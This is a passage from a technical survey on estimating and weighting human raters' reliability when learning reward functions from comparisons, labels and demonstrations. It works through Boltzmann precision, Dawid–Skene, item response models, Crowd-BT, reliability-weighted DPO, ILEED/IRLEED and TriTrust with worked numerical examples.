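Estimating the size of the gap is more complicated. The pooled log-likelihood used one β for everybody. Giving each rater their own changes it to

log L(r) = Σₙ log σ(βᵢ₍ₙ₎ [r(wₙ) − r(lₙ)]),

where i(n) is the rater who made comparison n. For repeated comparisons of A with B, let yₙ be 1 if the rater chose A and 0 if they chose B. The best estimate of the gap g = r(A) − r(B) is the one at which

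Σₙ βᵢ₍ₙ₎ [yₙ − σ(βᵢ₍ₙ₎ g)] = 0.

The term in square brackets is the difference between what the rater did and what the model predicted, and β is its weight. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) derive the same expression for rewards that depend on many features in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Precision thus appears twice, as a weight and inside the prediction, and these two effects can oppose each other. If the current estimate of the gap is 1 and a rater with β = 3 picks the worse option, the answer pushes the estimate down with a force of 3 × 0.95 = 2.86. For a rater with β = 0.5, the force is only 0.31. If they pick the better option, the upward force is 0.14 for the precise rater and 0.19 for the imprecise one, because the precise rater's choice was so predictable that it added little information.

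Using the right β for each rater corrects the distortion that pooling caused earlier, when one rater had β = 3 and the other chose at random. The random rater gets a weight of zero, and the fit to the other's choices recovers the true gaps.

### Why a less precise rater can be more informative

Statisticians measure how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity by its Fisher information. For one comparison and an unknown gap g, this is the variance of β[y − σ(βg)], which equals

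I = β² p(1 − p), with p = σ(βg).

The factor β² grows with precision, while p(1 − p) shrinks because the answer becomes easier to predict. With n answers, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(nI), which gives the following figures when the true gap is 1.

| Precision β | Answers that are right | Information per answer | Answers needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
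| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 1,700 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 230 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 350 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 | 22,000 |

The rater with β = 10 would make about one mistake in 22,000 answers, so the last figure is only a rough guide. It does show that information about the size of the gap between A and B comes from occasional mistakes, which become rarer as the gap grows. A rater who never errs reveals that A is better than B but would give the same answers if A were ten times further ahead.

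Information is highest when βg is about 2.4, where the rater is right 92% of the time. The ideal precision β therefore depends on the gap g. It is 4.8 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.8 for a gap of 3.

A very precise rater becomes useful again if the observer can ask about options that are closer in value. Suppose three further options divide the gap of 1 into four equal steps. The rater with β = 10 is right 92% of the time on each step, and adding up the four estimated steps yields 0.44 units of information per answer about the whole gap, which equals the best figure in the table.

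### Choosing whom to ask

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, turned this observation into a rule for choosing raters, whom they call teachers. Their system represents the reward as a weighted sum of features and keeps a probability distribution over the unknown weights w. When a new pair of options comes up, the system considers each teacher in turn. It works out how that teacher might answer, how it would update its beliefs after each answer, and how far those beliefs would then be from the truth on average. It asks the teacher with the lowest expected error:

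β* = argmin over β of E[error(P(w | answer), w)].

The expectation averages over the weights the system currently considers possible and the answers a teacher with precision β would give. Barnett and colleagues tried two measures of error: the mean squared distance from the true weights, and log loss, which penalises beliefs that assign the true weights a low probability.

The best teacher depends on the system's prior beliefs. If those beliefs favor neither option, or are very spread out, a precise teacher rules out the most possibilities. If the system is already confident that A is better, a precise teacher will almost certainly confirm that, and a less precise one reveals more about how much better A is.

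They tested the rule on a simulated restaurant recommender. Each restaurant had scores for cleanliness, spiciness and whether it catered for vegans, and 21 teachers had values of β spaced evenly from 0 to 4. For each of 100 random pairs of restaurants, the system chose one teacher to ask. Over 100 repetitions, choosing teachers by the rule gave more accurate reward estimates on average than always asking the most precise teacher, picking one at random, or always asking one with β = 1. The system began with the most precise teachers and moved to less precise ones as its estimates became more certain.

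Barnett and colleagues also proved that the system's beliefs converge on the true weights if it keeps asking random questions of teachers whose β is positive and finite. Both conditions on β are necessary, because teachers with β = 0 reveal nothing and infallible teachers (infinite β) reveal only which option in each pair is better. Across many different pairs, infallible teachers' answers can show how the features trade off against each other, but not the overall scale of the rewards.

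The case for asking a less precise teacher depends on three conditions, the first of which is that the observer needs to know the size of the gap. If only the order matters, one answer from a rater with β = 10 is almost certain to be right for a gap of 1, while an answer from a rater with β = 2.4 is wrong one time in twelve.

The observer must also know β, because a rater's choices depend only on β times the gap. An observer who assumes β is 1 when it is really 2 will estimate every gap at twice its true size.

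Finally, the rater's mistakes must become rarer as the gap grows, in the way the Boltzmann model predicts. A rater who always knows the better option but presses the wrong button 10% of the time errs as often when the gap is enormous as when it is trivial, so the error rate doesn't show how large the gap is. An observer who assumed Boltzmann errors with β = 2.2 would conclude that every gap was 1. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that they assume known, constant values of β and that the Boltzmann model leaves out systematic biases.

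Liu and colleagues prove a similar result in *Dual Active Learning*, that the most precise teacher isn't necessarily the most informative. They infer that developers shouldn't rely only on lawyers and judges to compare answers to legal questions, because people from other fields can add useful insight. The theorem alone doesn't support this advice, because it applies to people who make random errors about the same reward. People without legal training may share misconceptions about the law, and those mistakes would mislead the observer instead of revealing how much better one answer is than another.

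### When questions have a cost

Barnett and colleagues' rule accounts only for the next answer and ignores its cost. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, by Freedman and colleagues, studies a system that has to act while it learns. It builds on the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a system repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. In the paper's version, the hidden-utility bandit, the system sees the outcome of each choice but not how good that outcome is. At every step it either makes a choice or pays for a teacher to compare two possible outcomes. It tries to earn the highest total utility after costs, with later steps counting for less.

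Their main example is a system that recommends conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. The system has to learn these values and what each conference publishes. ICLR offers 80% applications and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6, and ICML offers 20% applications and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applications were worth 6 instead of 8, the three types would stay in the same order, but ICML would be better, averaging 5.2 to ICLR's 5.0. The system therefore has to learn the sizes of the gaps as well as the order.

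Active Teacher Selection (ATS) keeps a probability distribution over everything unknown and simulates possible futures before each step. It can weigh the benefit of asking a particular professor against losing a day's recommendation. Freedman and colleagues ran it 25 times on each of 20 such tasks, with 1,000 steps per run. It earned the highest discounted reward and learned the most accurate values for the papers. When the system could choose when to ask but got a random professor each time, it usually failed to find the best conference.

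The comparison with simpler methods is less convincing. Those methods spent their first 50, 100 or 200 steps gathering data and then stuck with the conference that looked best. They could consult only the middle one of three professors, whose β was 0.01, while ATS could also ask one with β = 50. With the values above, the middle professor would prefer an application paper to a theory paper 52% of the time. The advantage of ATS must come partly from its access to a far better professor.

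Freedman and colleagues suggest that the middle professor is sometimes more informative, because the other professor's choices reveal only the order. This is right in principle, but each answer carries so little information that estimating a gap with a standard error of 1 would take about 40,000 answers.

They also applied ATS to a simulated trial of two COVID-19 vaccines, in which the "teachers" were diagnostic tests. A symptom survey cost $1.20, an antigen test $42 and a laboratory PCR test $62, and the more expensive tests were more precise. A method that randomly assigned patients to a vaccine or no vaccine earned slightly more than ATS because it paid for no tests, but it never identified the better vaccine. The methods with a fixed testing period found the better vaccine but spent too much on tests, while ATS found it with few tests.

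The researchers chose the symptom rates themselves, and the simulated tests may be too reliable. The β values they used, 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54, give accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93% for a gap of 1. But the gap between a patient with no symptoms and one with a fever was 7.5 in the simulation, and with a gap that large even the survey, which has the lowest β, would be right 94% of the time.

To estimate β, Freedman and colleagues give every teacher the same pair of options, one of which is known to be better. The log-odds that a teacher chooses the better option equal β times the gap in value between the two. If one teacher chooses it 73% of the time and another 95%, their log-odds are about 1 and 3, so the second is about three times as precise. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the gap, but an observer needs to know the gap to calculate each teacher's β.

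In a simulation of two teachers with true skill values of 0.01 and 1, the estimates had a mean squared error of 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25. Estimates this accurate can tell the two teachers apart but can't measure the weaker one's skill. The method also depends on knowing which option is better, and for most questions about what people value, nobody has a set of known correct answers.

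Freedman and colleagues also warn that estimates of β could track seniority, education or cultural background, and that a system relying on biased estimates would consult some groups too rarely. They suggest auditing the estimates and limiting how unevenly the system distributes its questions.

### When the precision values are wrong

A single β per person is a simplification, since a rater may be reliable about music and unreliable about economics. In *Dual Active Learning*, Liu and colleagues give each teacher a separate β for each topic and choose the question and the teacher together. They score each possible pairing by multiplying β²p(1 − p) by a measure of how uncertain the current estimate is about that comparison. The score therefore favours questions the data have not yet settled, and teachers whose answers to them are hard to predict but not random.

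One simulation used 1,000 questions from a pool of 10,000 and 20 teachers with β values between 0 and 2. Choosing both the questions and the teachers, rather than picking them at random, reduced the average error in the reward weights from 3.30 to 1.25. Choosing only the questions helped more than choosing only the teachers, with errors of 1.48 and 2.16 respectively.

The pattern was different on PRISM, the dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. Liu and colleagues sorted its raters into 14 groups and its questions into 22 topics, and estimated a β for each combination from the data. They then used the resulting reward models to pick the best of two to four answers to each question. With batches of 50 comparisons, the picked answers had an average human rating of 69.7 out of 100 when the full method chose both raters and questions, 69.3 when it chose only the raters, 68.4 when it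 chose only the questions, and 68.7 when both were random. The full method's gain over random choice was real but only about one point.

Liu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong β values by adding a random amount of up to 1, 2 or 3 to each teacher's true β and letting the method choose questions and teachers with the inflated values. The quality of the resulting decisions stayed roughly the same. This is encouraging, but the test included only overestimates, and the wrong values affected only the choice of questions and teachers. They note that even small errors can change that choice when two candidates have similar scores.

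Errors in β do more harm when β is used in the fit itself. If every β is twice its true value, all the estimated gaps between options are half their true size, but the ranking and the trade-offs stay the same. Errors in the ratios between people's βs are worse because they distort the relative sizes of the gaps, as pooling did when it treated a reliable rater and a random one as equally precise.

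## Estimating skill when nobody knows the right answer

The weights in the previous section depend on how often each person is right, which an observer who doesn't know the right answers can't check directly. The usual approach is to estimate skill and answers together. The observer guesses the answers from the votes, scores each person against those guesses, gives higher scorers more weight, and uses the weighted votes to improve the guesses, then repeats the process from the scoring step until the estimates stop changing. Versions of this method exist for labels, comparisons and demonstrations.

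### Dawid–Skene, step by step

Dawid and Skene devised their version in 1979 for the clinicians mentioned earlier. A small example has five people and seven yes-or-no questions.

| Question | Ann | Bob | Cal | Dee | Eli | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | no | no | yes | no | no | no |
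| 5 | no | no | no | yes | no | no |
| 6 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 7 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |

To simplify the arithmetic, suppose that yes and no are equally likely beforehand and that each person's accuracy doesn't depend on which answer is right.

The loop starts by treating the majority answers as correct. Ann and Bob each match them on six questions out of seven (86%), and Cal, Dee and Eli each match them on five (71%). The log-odds weights from the previous section are then ln 6 = 1.79 for Ann and Bob and ln 2.5 = 0.92 for the others. On question 7, Ann and Bob's votes for yes add up to 3.58, and the other three votes, for no, add up to 2.75. The probability of yes is σ(3.58 − 2.75), or 70%, so the weighted vote overturns the majority. The other six answers stay the same, each with a probability of 99%.

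In the next round, the loop scores people against these probabilities. Ann earns 0.99 of a point on each of the first six questions and 0.70 on question 7, so her accuracy is 95%. Losing credit on question 7 lowers Cal's accuracy to 61%.

| | Accuracy of Ann and Bob | Accuracy of Cal, Dee and Eli | Probability of "yes" on question 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 86% | 71% | 70% |
| Round 2 | 95% | 61% | 99% |
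| Round 3 | 99.7% | 57% | over 99.9% |

The estimates settle at 100% for Ann and Bob and 57% for the others, which is far too certain for only seven questions. Ann's and Bob's estimates rise because the two never disagree. If Bob had copied all of Ann's answers, their records would be the same, and the loop would be counting one person's opinion twice.

The full method allows for people who make one kind of mistake more often than another. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, write out its steps for comparisons, where the possible answers are "A is better", "B is better" and "tie". Let Cⱼ(t, k) be the probability that person j answers k when the right answer is t, and let π(t) be the share of questions whose right answer is t. If yᵢⱼ is person j's answer to question i, the probability that t is the right answer to question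 i is

γᵢ(t) = π(t) ∏ⱼ Cⱼ(t, yᵢⱼ) / Σₛ π(s) ∏ⱼ Cⱼ(s, yᵢⱼ).

The method then re-estimates Cⱼ(t, k) as the share of person j's answers that were k, weighting each question i by γᵢ(t). It also resets π(t) to the average of γᵢ(t) over all questions. It then recomputes γᵢ(t) from these estimates and repeats. A rater who avoids commitment by calling many pairs a tie gets high values of Cⱼ(t, tie), so the method treats that rater's ties as weak evidence of the right answer.

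Estimating separate error rates for yes and no requires more data. When applied to the seven-question table, this version of the method keeps the majority's answer to question 7. Dee said yes to every question whose majority answer was yes, so the estimated chance of Dee saying no to such a question is zero. Since Dee said no to question 7, the method gives yes a probability of zero there, and no later round can change this. Each round makes the recorded answers at least as probable as before, but the loop can stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones without being the best overall.

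### How much the loop improves on a majority vote

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) compared three ways of combining labels from simulated annotators: a majority vote, a vote weighted by each annotator's running reliability score, and Dawid–Skene. The weighted vote barely improved on the majority vote, while Dawid–Skene recovered the right labels markedly more often. The best text classifier also performed better when trained on the Dawid–Skene labels. Because the annotators were simulated, the comparison shows how the methods perform when people err in the way the simulation assumes.

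The weighted sum may have performed poorly because its weights are too similar. If Ann's and Bob's votes each counted 0.86 and the other three votes each counted 0.71, the three would still win question 7 by 2.14 to 1.71. Log-odds weights grow much faster than accuracy as a voter's accuracy nears 100%, so two good voters can outweigh three mediocre ones.

Neither Dawid–Skene nor a reliability score allows for some questions being harder than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for analysing exams, does so by giving each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty d. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − d). A person with an ability of 1 is right 73% of the time when the difficulty is 0 and 12% when it is 3. On a yes-or-no question, 12% is much worse than guessing, so richer versions add a guessing floor, which at 50% would raise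 the 12% to 56%. Some also include a "discrimination" value for how sharply a question separates able people from the rest.

Exam boards know the correct answers, but Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026) fitted item response models without using such answers in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*. Their method starts from the majority vote, then alternates between estimating the answers and estimating the traits of people and questions. They used six datasets, each with between 20 and 2,571 annotators, for which experts had separately supplied correct labels. The majority vote can be a poor starting point. In one dataset, where people sorted music clips by genre, the majority was right 70% of the time and the average annotator 73%.

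Wullschleger and colleagues checked their ability estimates against those from models that had the correct answers. The two sets agreed closely on every dataset but one. An observer can therefore often rank people by skill without an answer key, at least when the errors resemble those in these datasets. The difficulty estimates were less dependable, and the guessing floors were the hardest to recover. Item response models gave the most accurate labels on four of the six datasets, but only by small margins over the next-best method, which suggests that their main benefit is consistency across datasets.

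GLAD, an older method used for comparison and published by Whitehill and co-authors in 2009, is closer to the Boltzmann choice model. In GLAD, the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ × eᵞ), where eᵞ measures how easy the question is. If θ is precision and eᵞ is the reward gap, this is the formula for a Boltzmann rater. As a question gets harder, the answers approach random guessing instead of becoming reliably wrong.

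### Comparisons

When the data are comparisons, the loop estimates a score for each option instead of a right answer for each question. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and co-authors introduced in 2013, adds one number per rater to the Bradley–Terry model. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give its formula as

P(rater k prefers A to B) = qₖ σ(s(A) − s(B)) + (1 − qₖ) σ(s(B) − s(A)),

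where s(A) is the score of option A and qₖ is the probability that rater k reports the preference that the scores imply instead of its opposite. A rater with qₖ = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with qₖ = 0.5 gives no information, and one with qₖ = 0 always reports the reverse. The method looks for the scores and the values of q that make the recorded comparisons most probable.

Because the scores place all the options on one scale, the loop can assess raters who never judged the same pair. If other people's choices put A above B and B above C, the scores predict A over C, and the loop can check a rater's choice between A and C against that prediction even if nobody else compared the two.

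Crowd-BT and the Boltzmann model describe different kinds of unreliability. In Crowd-BT with q = 0.9, a rater picks the better option 60% of the time when the gap is 0.5, 86% when it is 3, and never more than 90%, however large the gap. This fits the rater in the previous section who presses the wrong button one time in ten. A mistake on an easy pair is an ordinary slip in Crowd-BT, but in the Boltzmann model it is strong evidence that the gap is small or the rater is imprecise.

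### Reliability weights for language models

Several methods from 2026 apply the loop to the comparisons developers use to train chatbots. Huang and colleagues run Dawid–Skene on the raw votes and train on the answers it infers, dropping every pair it labels a tie. They also weight each remaining comparison by how strongly the reliable annotators agree. An evenly split comparison gets a weight of 0.5, and unanimous ones get more, up to 1.

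They tested this on the helpfulness votes in MultiPref (10,461 comparisons from 227 annotators) and HelpSteer2 (11,824 comparisons). They trained two language models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, with DPO and two of its variants. The benchmarks measured how often the trained models' answers beat those of GPT-4 models. Adding the reliability method raised 32 of the 36 scores and lowered the other four by about a point or less. Gains were typically smaller with DPO on MultiPref, where one model's score on a set of hard user queries rose from 43.7% to 46.6% and the other's fell from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest gains came with SimPO, one of the variants, on HelpSteer2. Training with SimPO alone had lowered one model's win rate from 32% to 12%, and adding the reliability method raised it to 26%.

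It is less clear how much of the gain comes from knowing who is skilled. When Huang and colleagues kept the weights but replaced the Dawid–Skene labels with simple voting, the advantage over DPO almost disappeared, so the Dawid–Skene step matters. But that step also removes many contested pairs, raising the share of ties from 12% to 29% in MultiPref and from 12% to 32% in HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated all votes listed in the same position as one person's. The method still helped, which fits the idea that much of the gain comes from removing doubtful comparisons.

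Dawid–Skene assumes a single right answer, which Huang and colleagues describe as a statistical summary, not a claim that only one preference is correct. But most disagreements in MultiPref could be about taste or how to read the prompt, and a rater with unusual but consistent tastes will get a low reliability score.

The lowest scores in MultiPref had a more mundane cause. They belonged mainly to annotators who had judged very few comparisons, so the method had little to go on. The standard remedy is shrinkage, which moves an uncertain estimate towards the group's average. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses it for a related problem, which is that people use rating scales differently. Some people rarely score anything below 60, and others use the whole range from 0 to 100. Raj fits a line for each person that converts a reward model's score into that person's rating, and blends its slope with the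 average slope. The person's own estimate gets the weight

ω = τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is how much slopes truly vary between people and V is the sampling error of this person's estimate. If τ² is 1 and V is 3, the person's own data count for a quarter and the average for three-quarters. For 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset, this reduced the error in predicting their ratings from 25.5 points to 23.3, or by 8.6%, compared with using one line for everybody. Separate lines without shrinkage gave an error of 23.7. The correction left the reward model's accuracy at picking the better of two answers unchanged at 68.3%, because stretching or shifting a scale doesn't reorder the options. It corrects for people's use of numbers and doesn't measure their skill, but the same blending formula could steady skill estimates for people who have answered few questions.

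For datasets with a single anonymous judgment per pair, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates a reliability weight w for each comparison instead of each person. The weight plays the same role as q in Crowd-BT. Training uses the comparison as recorded when w is 1, ignores it when w is 0.5, and reverses it when w is 0. With so many weights, the model could fit any data, so the method adds a penalty for lowering a weight. A comparison keeps a weight of exactly 1 unless the model's prediction strongly contradicts it.

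Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how well any method can detect reversed labels. Suppose the true reward function is known and half of all labels have been reversed at random. If the rewards of two answers differ by g, any method that decides from a single judgment whether its label was reversed will be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + exp(|g|)), which is 12% for a gap of 2. Reversed labels can therefore be detected reliably only when one answer is clearly better.

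In one experiment, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on 19,852 comparisons after a random share of the labels had been reversed. A separate reward model compared its outputs with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a 50% win rate means the two were judged equally good.

| Share of labels reversed | DPO | Reliability-weighted DPO | PLC-DPO, a rival method |
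|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 53.7% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 54.2% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 54.0% |

The weighted method held its performance as the labels got worse, even though it reduced the weight of only about 30% of the reversed labels, along with 11% to 13% of the untouched ones. Its advantage when no labels had been reversed suggests that giving less weight to surprising comparisons is useful in itself, perhaps because the original data contain errors too. Random reversals are the easiest case. Luo and colleagues note that if the wrong labels depend on some feature of the answers, even a minority of them can push the first fit in the wrong direction, and the rest of the procedure relies on that fit.

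### Skill that varies by topic

In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) replaced the constant precision β in the Boltzmann model with a function β(A, B) that depends on the two options being compared. For each teacher, β is high near the centre of their region of expertise and falls with distance from it. When the options come from two different regions, every teacher can have low precision. For example, neither a cook nor a lawyer may be able to judge reliably whether a recipe is better than a contract.

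They tested the idea with PEBBLE, an algorithm that learns a reward function from comparisons between short clips of behaviour while it trains an agent on that reward. Four simulated teachers with different specialities compared clips from two tasks: balancing a pole on a cart and making a simulated figure walk. When a random teacher answered each question, the average final score out of 1,000 was 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When the teacher with the highest β for each question answered it, the averages were 756 and 890. There were only five runs and the balancing scores varied widely between them, but the improvement in walking was large compared with the variation between runs.

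Choosing questions to suit the teachers gave mixed results. Comparing only similar clips, which keeps each question within one speciality, raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because very similar clips make uninformative questions. A compromise between similarity and informativeness scored 794 and 939.

In these experiments, the algorithm received each teacher's β for every question, so the results show how much it helps to know people's specialities, not whether a method can discover them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman reported that early attempts to discover them proved difficult. Liu and colleagues made some progress by estimating β for groups of PRISM raters and topics. In 2025, Czempin, Freedman and co-authors went further with a method that, as Hosseini and colleagues describe it, learns the reward function and each annotator's context-dependent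 β together from the comparisons. It assumes that nobody systematically prefers the worse option, and it uses a small set of trusted comparisons to decide which version of the trained model to keep. Those comparisons serve as a partial answer key, which the original problem lacked.

### Demonstrations

Demonstrators seldom face identical situations, so an observer can't simply count how often each one matches the majority. The 2022 method by Beliaev and colleagues, called ILEED, instead learns a single policy and treats each demonstrator as a noisy copy of it. In a state s with |A| possible actions, demonstrator i chooses action a with probability

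πᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) π(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / |A|,

where π is the policy the method is trying to learn and ρᵢ(s) is the demonstrator's expertise in that state, between 0 and 1. If there are four actions and π always picks the best one, a demonstrator with an expertise of 0.6 picks it 70% of the time. The method finds the policy and the expertise values that make the recorded actions most probable, by minimising the loss

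L = − average of log πᵢ(a | s) over all recorded actions.

Demonstrator i's expertise in state s is ρᵢ(s) = σ(f(s) · ωᵢ), where f(s) describes which skills the state requires and ωᵢ describes how good the demonstrator is at each. Expertise can therefore vary between states. If one person is good at washing dishes and another at vacuuming, the policy can learn each task from the person who does it well.

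Beliaev and colleagues report that ILEED beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average. It helped most when good demonstrators were rare. In a small simulated world with moving obstacles, one demonstrator acted almost perfectly and nine almost at random. Ordinary imitation earned a reward of 0.18, and ILEED earned 0.91. With recordings of six people using a robot arm to place a nut on a peg, ILEED raised the average success rate over seven combinations of operators from 61.6% to 66.4%. With the data from all six operators, which a developer would normally use, both methods succeeded 78% of the time.

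The method's expertise estimates also tracked real skill at chess. It analyzed endgames by players in five rating bands without access to the ratings or the results, and its estimates rose steadily from 0.921 for the weakest band to 0.933 for the strongest.

Only one of the four experiments let expertise vary by state, because doing so didn't improve performance in the others. In that experiment, each of three simulated demonstrators had mastered a different one of three tasks. When they acted almost at random on the tasks they hadn't mastered, the best demonstrator averaged 0.44 over all three tasks and ILEED reached 0.70. When all three demonstrators were good at every task, they scored 0.94 and ILEED scored 0.89, so the extra flexibility slightly reduced performance.

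ILEED can confuse a poor demonstrator with an expert whose best policy is to vary their actions. If everyone turns left 70% of the time at a junction with two exits, the ideal policy may be to do just that, or it may be to always turn left, with every demonstrator having an expertise of 0.4. Both explanations fit the data equally well, much as a single rater's choices can't separate precision from the reward gap. Beliaev and colleagues prove that ILEED can tell such explanations apart if it knows which skills each state requires and those skills overlap enough between states.

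ILEED learns what to do, not what people value, and it has no place for a demonstrator who reliably pursues the wrong thing. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, address both points with a method called IRLEED. Each demonstrator acts on a personal version of the reward function,

rᵢ = r + εᵢ,

and chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(βᵢ Qᵢ), where Qᵢ is the long-run value of an action under rᵢ. The deviation εᵢ captures individual bias, and βᵢ captures precision. The deviation would also absorb a difference in personal values, because the model has no separate term for one.

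Beliaev and Pedarsani motivate the method with a result about plain IRL. When every demonstrator provides the same number of recordings and the algorithm matches the feature totals of the pooled data, the policy it learns earns exactly the average of what the demonstrators earned. Adding poor demonstrators therefore drags the result down, and no amount of data lifts it above the average. (Methods that learn from rankings of demonstrations can also escape this ceiling.)

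IRLEED fits r, the deviations and the precisions together. If reward is a weighted sum of features with shared weights θ, each step changes θ in proportion to

Σᵢ βᵢ (feature totals observed from demonstrator i − feature totals the model predicts for i).

More precise demonstrators thus have more influence on the shared reward. The same differences, taken separately for each demonstrator, adjust that demonstrator's εᵢ. The precision βᵢ falls if the modelled demonstrator gets more reward under rᵢ than the real one, and rises if it gets less.

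This fit alone would let the algorithm set the shared reward to zero and explain each person entirely by their own deviation. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising squared deviations. Suppose three park visitors behave as if the penalties for trampling flowers were 2, 3 and 7. A shared penalty of 4 minimises the sum of the squared deviations, with individual deviations of −2, −1 and 3. The true reward function is one of several equally good solutions, so the method isn't guaranteed to find it. An error common to all the visitors would simply shift the shared value.

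The clearest test was a simulated grid with rewards in three corners. Five demonstrators with random deviations visited one corner too often. Plain IRL assigned that corner an especially high reward, while IRLEED removed most of the excess and came closer to the true rewards. Over 121 combinations of bias and precision, IRLEED's policies did 30% better than plain IRL's on average. The advantage was largest when demonstrators were precise but biased, where a model of random error alone would be least useful. However, the random deviations averaged zero, so pooling data from several demonstrators was bound to cancel part of them.

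The researchers compared IRLEED with IQ-Learn, a modern IRL method that IRLEED extends, on two standard control tasks. When imprecise and biased demonstrators landed a simulated spacecraft, the average demonstrator earned 46% as much reward as the best one. IQ-Learn earned 68% as much as the best demonstrator, and IRLEED earned 128%. IQ-Learn beat the average demonstrator, which shows that the ceiling applies to exact matching of feature totals and not to every practical algorithm. When the researchers trained the methods on recordings alone, ILEED reached 84% of the best demonstrator's reward and IRLEED reached 134%.

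The tests on two Atari games combined recordings from a trained program with recordings of skilled human players. IRLEED scored 910 in Space Invaders and 9,336 in Qbert, compared with 755 and 8,182 for IQ-Learn. These tests showed how well the methods handled mismatched data more than how well they judged human skill, since the human recordings came from web browsers with different colours and timing, and every method trained on them alone did poorly. Outside the grid, Beliaev and Pedarsani measured how well the policies performed, not whether the inferred rewards were right. A method can play well using a reward function that misrepresents what people want in situations the game never presents.

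People may also reach the same goal in different ways. REPRESENT, a 2025 method, separates a reward for the shared task from each demonstrator's personal strategy, so a cautious driver and a brisk one could both count as competent. A model that allows for only bias and noise would have to treat at least one of them as mistaken.

### Raters who are reliably wrong

An observer can reverse the answers of someone who is usually wrong only after finding out who that is. Hosseini and colleagues built a method, TriTrust, that tries to find such people during training. It gives each rater a trust value αₖ that can be negative:

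P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(αₖ [R(A) − R(B)]).

A positive value works like precision in the Boltzmann model. A value near zero gives the rater almost no influence, and a negative value makes the method treat each choice as its opposite.

After each comparison, training moves αₖ in proportion to

[y − σ(αₖ ΔR)] × ΔR,

where ΔR is the current estimate of R(A) − R(B) and y is 1 if the rater chose A and 0 otherwise. Suppose ΔR is 2 and αₖ is 0. Choosing A moves the trust value up by 1 unit and choosing B moves it down by 1, so a rater who answers at random goes nowhere on average. If that rater's trust has drifted up to 1, choosing A adds only 0.24 and choosing B subtracts 1.76, which brings it back towards zero. A rater who keeps choosing B ends up with negative trust.

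These updates make sense only if ΔR has the right sign, and the comparisons alone can't establish that, because multiplying the reward function and all the trust values by −1 leaves every predicted choice unchanged. If three raters prefer soup to cake and a fourth prefers cake to soup, two explanations fit equally well: soup is better and the fourth rater tends to choose the worse option, or cake is better and the first three do. An agent trained on a reward function with the wrong sign would seek out what people want to avoid.

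Which of the two versions TriTrust learns depends on its starting point. All rewards start at zero and all trust values start equal, so the first step is ordinary pooling, and the larger side sets the reward function's direction. Trust then rises for raters who agree with that direction and falls for the others, which reinforces it. The result is right only under the reliable-majority condition, which requires that raters who track the true reward outnumber those who systematically oppose it. Raters who answer at random count for neither side.

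Hosseini and colleagues tested how sharp this condition is with simulated raters, repeating each test 200 times. TriTrust always found the right direction with three reliable raters and one opposed rater, who favoured the worse option. It never did with one reliable rater and three opposed. When training began from large random rewards instead of zero, it succeeded only 36% of the time even with three reliable raters, because the random start had already picked a direction. They then tested all 66 possible mixtures of reliable, random and opposed raters in a group of ten. The method was right about 99% of the time when reliable raters outnumbered opposed ones, close to half the time when the numbers were equal, and almost never when opposed raters outnumbered reliable ones. Each rater in these tests judged the same number of pairs. Because the first step pools all comparisons regardless of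 who made them, one opposed rater who supplied most of the data could presumably also make the method learn the wrong direction.

TriTrust was also used to train agents on simulated control tasks, with four raters who never judged the same pair. When one of the four always favoured the worse option, TriTrust succeeded on about 85% of attempts at a sweeping task. PEBBLE, which weights all raters equally, hardly ever succeeded, and a method that filters out suspicious comparisons succeeded about half as often as TriTrust. The margins were smaller when the fourth rater answered at random. On a walking task with 500 comparisons, TriTrust's average score was 533 with two reliable raters, two random raters and one consistently opposed rater. Replacing the opposed rater with a third random one lowered the score to 263, because TriTrust can reverse a consistently opposed rater's answers but can't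 learn anything from random ones.

The raters in all these tests were artificial, and real people seldom give the opposite of the right answer consistently. A rater who does might be a saboteur or might have read the scale backwards. A single trust value would poorly describe a rater who is misled only on some topics. When Hosseini and colleagues simulated a rater who reversed only half of the answers, the trust value was close to zero, so the method gave almost no weight to any of the rater's answers, including the good ones.

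The same sign ambiguity affects other methods in this section. Wullschleger and colleagues point out that the simpler item response models fit the data equally well if every answer and every ability is reversed, so they start from the majority vote to avoid this. Luo and colleagues start from an ordinary DPO fit for the same reason. A single comparison with a trustworthy answer could settle the overall sign, but it wouldn't reveal an error that most people make on only some of the questions.

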